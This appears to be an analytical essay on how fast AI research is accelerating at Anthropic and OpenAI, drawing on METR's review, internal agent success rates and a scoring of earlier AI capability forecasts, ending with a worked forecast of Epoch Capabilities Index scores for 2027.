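A ratio can be high because recent growth was fast or because earlier growth was slow. METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high, including that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* similarly argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the frontier. This fits the public index, on which OpenAI's models held most of the records from late 2024 until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

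OpenAI's own figures show a smaller change. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, though some of the difference could come from the different benchmarks. If points on OpenAI's and Anthropic's indices are roughly comparable, Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as the frontier that OpenAI tracks. A company can improve that fast while it is catching up, but once it leads, it can keep up the pace only by pulling far ahead of everyone else, and as of November the leading companies' models were still close together in public rankings.

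Doubling the public trend of 14 points a year would not give a sound forecast for the whole frontier, because METR studied only one company and compared it with its own past. But Anthropic's unreleased models are a reason not to rely on the public trend alone, since they may already contain some of next year's public progress.

METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, automating more of the research could speed it up further, and growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. However, the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could make the estimate too high.

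### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it. The public version has a table showing which kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. For example, METR found no significant limit on algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, but readers cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

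More disclosure might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR writes that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

METR, an outside evaluator, compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

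Anthropic's published estimates have moved toward METR's. thezvi notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, compared with 1.7 times in the Haiku card. On the day METR's study appeared, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Based on both documents, Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

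### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI R&D work is done by AI, not how good the resulting models are. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

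This index is very hard to extrapolate well because its two observations are compatible with very different paths. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, which is more natural for a share that cannot exceed 100%, it will reach 92% by then. The observations are also compatible with the forecast by Todd, quoted by thezvi, that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year.

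The share is also a poor measure of the pace of progress. It rose more than 25-fold in six months, while the AECI's growth roughly doubled over a year. The tasks that Claude leads may be the easiest to delegate, and the remaining ones may determine how quickly a project finishes. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

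OpenAI's data are closer to an ordinary test because they record whether agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

For its September report, which covered January to July, OpenAI had an AI agent examine each session, estimate how long a person would have needed and judge whether the work had succeeded. Nobody timed people doing these tasks. OpenAI used only tasks with a clear outcome and dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If researchers often abandon failed work without leaving a clear result, excluding uncertain outcomes makes the success rate too high. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method for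 the November report, so the two series should not be joined.

In the September data, a person had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the success rates because the definition allows human direction and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

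The kind of work matters as much as its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the Russian article above and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows describe specific tasks and others describe broad categories, which can overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
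| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (category) | 69% |
| Analysis (category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These differences make the trend hard to interpret. Suppose researchers at first ask agents to monitor runs and to write serving code equally often. The average success rate is then 52%. If monitoring later makes up three quarters of the requests, the average rises to about 66%, although the agents have not improved at either task. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the reported rise. Such changes can also hide improvement, because people tend to give harder work to an agent they trust. To remove the effect, OpenAI would have to publish a trend for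 each kind of work or hold the mix of work constant.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period and so shows no trend. Naam estimates from both companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% time horizons implied by the models' index scores, using the rule of five points per doubling, are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so the gap was widening.

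Part of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR bases its times on general programmers, and specialists may be up to ten times faster. If the estimates at OpenAI and Google describe each company's own experts, a fair comparison would divide the gaps by up to ten. Dividing by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or a lag of seven to nine months if horizons double every 131 days. Without this adjustment, the lag would be almost two years. Naam accepts the point about experts but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. He is right that part of the gap remains unexplained, but a factor of three or four is a much weaker objection to the benchmarks than a factor of 33.

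Problems with the requests or tools are another possible cause. A benchmark task has a solution and complete instructions, while a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may fail. If this happens with one request in five, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. If it happens with one in ten, an agent that solves 80% of the other requests has a recorded success rate of 72%. Naam tried to correct OpenAI's data for these problems, which is why his figure of 16 minutes is higher than the uncorrected value. He says the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. But the size of the correction matters, because results at a high success threshold are very sensitive to failures the model did not cause.

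OpenAI's four published rates can be used to check the claim about the trend. The calculation uses METR's formula, in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount β with each doubling of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the four-to-eight-hour range is twice that.

- In March the log-odds were −1.21 and −1.90, so β was 0.69.
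- In October they were −0.16 and −0.62, so β was 0.46.

Extending each line to shorter tasks gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Over those seven months, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew by a factor of only 1.3, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is only a little slower than METR's middle trend, which would multiply a horizon by 3.1 over the same period. Whether the gap is widening quickly therefore depends on the required success rate.

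Both rows are rough, since two points determine each line exactly and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. β may also have fallen simply because, as agents improve, a growing share of their remaining failures are ones that no agent could avoid. Such failures lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. At October's slope, if one request in ten were impossible, the apparent 80% horizon would shrink by almost two thirds but the 50% horizon by less than a third.

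Company records also differ from benchmarks in how tasks are selected. METR tests every model on the same tasks, whatever their difficulty. Researchers at a company may do some quick jobs themselves and give a model short tasks only when they are stuck, which would make the short tasks in the records harder than average. They may also avoid delegating long tasks that they expect the model to fail. Both habits would make success rates fall less steeply with task length and so shorten the estimated 80% horizon. It is unclear how common these habits are at OpenAI or Google.

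METR's findings at Anthropic complicate Naam's conclusion, since they include evidence that index growth sometimes understated real-world effects. An agent can also be useful well below 80% reliability. If checking a result takes ten minutes and doing the work takes three hours, a researcher saves time even when half the attempts fail. Naam has shown that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised inside a company, but his data are much less informative about whether agents speed up research, because people supervise most of that research.

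### What made Anthropic faster

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae. Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, and removing AI's share of the speedup would leave it at about 1.2 times. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Most of that contribution comes from assisting human researchers, with little fully autonomous work so far.

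Staff surveys give much higher numbers. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. If AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

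People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked participants how AI tools changed the value of their work. Participants estimated that the tools multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains from AI.

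Measuring code output avoids this problem but raises others. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a strong assumption, because agents can easily write more lines than a task needs. Colleagues at METR disagree with him.

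People may answer more carefully when asked about trade-offs. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, someone willing to give up 40% of the team would have to believe that agents multiply its output by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The factor would be lower if a smaller team dropped its least productive work first.

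Human researchers still supply most of the main ideas. At OpenAI, staff working on later training and safety credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model with Codex, the company's coding agent. These accounts agree with METR's description of AI as mainly an assistant at Anthropic.

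The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead find, according to Naam's summary, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR's statement rules out only an acceleration in training compute, so it does not contradict the finding about inputs in general. Training compute is one input among several. A company can increase its total spending faster by hiring more researchers, buying better data or running more experiments, while its training runs grow at the same rate as before.

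The explanations also overlap, because AI agents are an expense. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. An economist who adds up inputs can count this money as spending, while METR would count the progress from the same agents as a gain from AI. Separating the two would require knowing how much progress Anthropic would have made if it had spent its money for agents on people or experiments instead.

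The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and it rose together with the use of Codex. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown considerably. An agent that designs more experiments is of little use without chips to run them on, so it is difficult to tell how much of the increase is due to Codex.

A rough calculation shows how much faster efficiency would have to improve if training compute did not speed up. Suppose, as in the earlier table on effective compute, that training compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency improves sixfold, and the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of their product. Progress at 1.9 times the usual pace then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 30^1.9, or about 640, each year. With training compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to improve almost 130-fold a year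 instead of sixfold. If efficiency usually improved threefold a year, it would have to improve about 34-fold instead. Efficiency here includes better data and reinforcement learning tasks, as well as training aimed at the kinds of task in the AECI. Even so, these numbers explain METR's initial doubts and give some support to the view that part of the increase is specific to the index or to Anthropic's slow start.

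Todd argued in May that AI assistance was probably not enough to explain the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one considered the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Todd instead suspected a large increase in computing power. His explanation is compatible with METR's finding if the increase kept training compute on its existing growth path after a period of smaller runs.

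OpenAI's pretraining losses suggest that developers are improving pretraining again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes these losses for a series of models. They changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except that the larger GPT-4.5 did better. They then fell considerably up to GPT-6.2, and further for an unreleased model. Progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore seems to have come mostly from later stages of training. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI used little held-out text and changed how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The losses also combine the effects of larger runs and better methods, so they cannot be used to measure how much AI contributed to either.

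The cause of the acceleration matters for a forecast mainly if spending growth changes. If more money explains most of the acceleration, Anthropic needs ever larger budgets to maintain its pace, whereas if better agents explain it, the pace could hold on a flat budget and rise with each stronger model. While budgets keep growing and agents keep improving, as they did throughout 2026, the two explanations lead to similar forecasts for the next year.

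## How earlier forecasts of AI capability turned out

A forecast published in advance cannot be adjusted to suit the outcome, as a backtest can. Such forecasts can also be used to compare human judgement with fitted lines. Only a few exist for AI, and most concern tests of mathematics and programming.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually answer a question about a quantity with a median and an interval. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value about 80% of the time. Checking calibration takes many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten 80% intervals will find that six or fewer contain the true value about one time in eight. Calibration also doesn't measure precision, since an interval from 0% to 100% for a benchmark score always contains the result but gives no information about it.

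For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* (2025) defines it as

(1 − P)²,

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The scores are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Exaggeration costs points on average. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

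The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people in a survey whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. OpenAI did so in all three areas that could be scored.

| Risk area | Median probability of a rise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the loss comes from the question about chemical and biological risks, where many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. But three questions about one company are far too few to show that these forecasters are bad.

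### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts for four benchmarks with the results. The record on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% at the start. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on a video recognition benchmark was also somewhat faster than expected. Progress on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image recognition withstands deliberate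 attempts to fool it, was slower than expected.

The MATH forecast of 12.7% was far too low only because Google published its Minerva result on the day the question closed. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been too high. A forecast for a single date can therefore look accurate or badly wrong depending on when one company publishes its results.

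Hypermind's software may also have made the errors look worse, since it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026, without this limit. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

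Researchers in the field would probably have done no better. When Steinhardt first saw the forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025, he was surprised at how high it was. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Forecasts for the next year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave similar forecasts on the same date and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated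 that combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) had predicted the same benchmarks. He ranked the groups as follows:

1. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself, about equal
2. AI experts in the tournament
3. superforecasters in the tournament
4. Hypermind's forecasters

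The rankings of the two tournament groups are tentative because the tournament asked about 2024 instead of 2023. Steinhardt therefore judged their forecasts against Metaculus' newer forecast for 2024 rather than an actual result. That forecast gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. The experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH was only 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached.

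Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. One tournament participant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. The other participants were therefore partly forecasting the performance of a model that already existed.

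### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares outcomes at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from an AI Digest survey of 421 people. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Among them, 73% said they had experience in AI, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

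The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the forecast gain. For the four percentage scores, gains are in log-odds, as in the section on the capability index, because a percentage point is harder to gain near 100%. RE-Bench has its own scale, where 1 is a human expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
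| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Progress ranged from half to almost twice the forecast rate, and averaged about 1.2 times that rate. These forecasts were much closer than those in Steinhardt's first year, when the gain on MATH was almost four times the forecast.

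The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but some of that accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% while the survey was open. Epoch AI says the median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% too low and the median of those made after it was around 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled. The starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%.

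Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench. Some ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test was hard, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents forecast scores that were too high, arguing that companies were training for the benchmark and that scores usually rise fast in the middle of the range. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate, which makes it more plausible that faulty problems were a cause.

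The trend forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues covered three of the survey's benchmarks. Their high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about as far off as the survey's median, and both of their Cybench forecasts were much too low, as was the survey's. The survey did better on RE-Bench, where the fitted trend reached the human baseline about a year later than AI systems did. On these three benchmarks, fitting curves had no clear advantage over surveying interested people, who could look at trends themselves.

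Respondents' views on when human-level machines would arrive also made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Revenue and public concern

The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. About half of this error, in proportional terms, came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure gives $21.8 billion.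 The rest of the error arose because revenue grew to 4.8 times its true starting level.

The forecasters overestimated how quickly public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about safety to dominate public attention within the year.

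Participants could also add 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the outcome. The average was 81%, so they were almost perfectly calibrated overall, but for revenue it was only 58%. About 110 to 150 people gave valid intervals on each question, and they may have been more careful than the other participants. All the intervals for a benchmark are also scored against the same result, so the 149 intervals for RE-Bench are not 149 separate tests of calibration.

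### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, announced the 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey in January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and the effect of AI on research speed. Its questions concern the whole year, so the forecasts can't be fully compared with outcomes until January 2027.

Other forecasts for 2026 have already turned out too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, recorded a forecast of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but models reached 33%. Its median forecasts for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 4 hours, and Naam's conversion from index scores gives about 9 hours for OpenAI's models in the autumn. If that conversion is right, the 3.5-hour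 forecast was about 1.4 doublings too low, or six months of progress on the 131-day trend.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon soon looked much too low, as described earlier. She did better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, forecasting a score of 169 at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, and Epoch AI's trend line reached 170 by the end of the year. Her two forecasts don't fit together well, because the 15-point rise from January's record of 154 to 169 implies three doublings of the time horizon, at five points per doubling. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, that gives a horizon of about 40 hours rather than 24. She could have found the difference in January by converting one forecast into the other's units.

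Forecasts in words are harder to score than numerical ones. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra revisits ten qualitative predictions five months early. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a series of new AI proofs, she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer examination the case was more ambiguous.

Progress also surprised people who follow new models closely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that models from late 2025 significantly exceeded its author's expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded them again after he had raised them. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI, so his forecast was probably too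 low for that company. However, METR's wider range for the total acceleration starts at 1.3, and other companies may have gained less.

Anthropic made a bolder forecast, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term more precisely and put the probability of reaching it by then at around 6%. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 showed no area of its research in which AI worked fully autonomously, so progress in the last few months would have to be very fast for the prediction to come true.

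### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 gave dates and numbers for many developments, so its authors can measure the pace of real events against the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had company valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April, and $500 billion in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

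AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combining the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which grew mostly as predicted. The graders preferred the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of compute can achieve than about how much compute there will be.

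The scenario's rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the acceleration would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. But the graders expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, to mid-2028.

The category results were mixed:

- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
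- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The lead of the top American company was zero to two months, instead of three to nine.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

The result for time horizons shows how much a grade can depend on what counts as the forecast. The grade for the research speed-up from AI has a similar problem. It was a pace of only 17%, but in a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. METR had meanwhile published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

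In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, using 75% for its calculations. The rise since the previous grading partly reflects the removal of old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute. The scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed in the survey the graders used. They also found no sign of the merger of Chinese AI projects that the scenario had described for mid-2026, but its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

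### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will automate programming and research. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they have been unstable. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, the group's model predicted a superhuman programmer in 2027 or 2028. In December, the forecast for full automation of programming moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of the shift to changes in the model, especially in how it treats AI's help with research, and less to new evidence about AI.

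The dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI for which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that the dates had become only slightly earlier by August. By then the group had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

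The largest change followed METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

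Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability for 2027 somewhat below 50%. It also argues that people who sharply revised their views because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies had already said about their progress.

In February, progress was graded at 75% of the scenario's pace, but three months later a new estimate placed events five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible because the first combines many measures and the second covers only the acceleration from AI at one company. But in February, research speed-up was among the categories furthest behind the scenario's pace. Such a large reversal suggests that the earlier estimates, the new one or both were poor.

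How accurate past forecasts look depends on the current forecast. Lifland distrusted the original model, which predicted a superhuman programmer in December 2028, and used 2030 instead. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. If his forecast of November 2026 is correct, even the model's date was too late.

### A small and uneven record

Steinhardt's two reviews, the AI Digest survey and the first grading of AI 2027 together contain about 30 scored questions, some of which overlap, since both the survey and AI 2027 cover SWE-bench Verified and company revenue. Errors within one year are also related. Reasoning models raised scores on all the programming and mathematics tests of 2025, so a forecaster who underestimated these models would have been wrong on several questions for the same reason.

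A formula shows how much this matters. If n errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. The survey's average ratio of 1.2 is thus hardly evidence that forecasters are generally too slow.

The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. Its own team has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so the misses could reflect either poor judgement or a willingness to make bold predictions.

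The choice of questions biases the record too. People set questions about benchmarks that current models do poorly on and that researchers care about, and developers then train for the same benchmarks, which favours fast progress. In Steinhardt's contest, models fell short of the forecast only on the one test of robustness. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned abilities relevant to AI research, so accurate forecasts there are weak evidence that forecasts about, for example, legal work would be accurate.

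The recorded outcomes are also uncertain. RE-Bench's score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, because nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of its tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, a difference half as large as the final forecast error. Forecasters who use past errors to set the width of a new interval therefore have to allow for errors in the recorded outcomes as well as in the forecasts.

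## A worked forecast for the next twelve months

The illustrative forecast below runs from the end of December 2026 to 31 December 2027 and uses figures public by early December 2026. Readers who disagree with an assumption can replace it and redo the calculation.

The forecast covers the highest score of any released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the longest 50% time horizon that METR has measured, and the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help. The third figure comes from work inside one company, some of it done with models that outsiders cannot use.

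### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The forecast starts from 170, the value of Epoch AI's trend line for 1 January 2027. The last frontier score under Epoch AI's old statistical method, GPT-6 Astra's 167 from September, is probably too low for December because newer models have come out since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 to 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on three tests of professional and scientific work. Two corrections to the trend value roughly cancel. GPT-6 Astra was 1.7 points above the line, which would justify a slightly higher start, but the record on any given day was set by a model released some weeks earlier, which lowers the starting value by about a point at the current pace.

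The public record has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year. Adding 15 points gives a central forecast of 185. If the whole frontier moved at Anthropic's internal pace, which is 1.9 times the old pace, the gain would be 28.5 points, for a forecast of about 199. That pace comes from a single company, so it is better used as a high case than as the central one.

For the error range, the best available evidence is the AI Digest survey for 2025. On its five benchmarks, the actual gain was 1.1, 0.5, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.0 times the median forecast. Being too high by a factor of two is as bad as being too low by a factor of two, so the calculation uses logarithms:

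typical error = √[((ln 1.1)² + (ln 0.5)² + (ln 1.9)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.0)²) / 5] ≈ 0.45.

If errors follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 times this value. Since e^(1.28 × 0.45) is about 1.8, the gain should be between 15/1.8 and 15 × 1.8, or 8.3 to 27 points.

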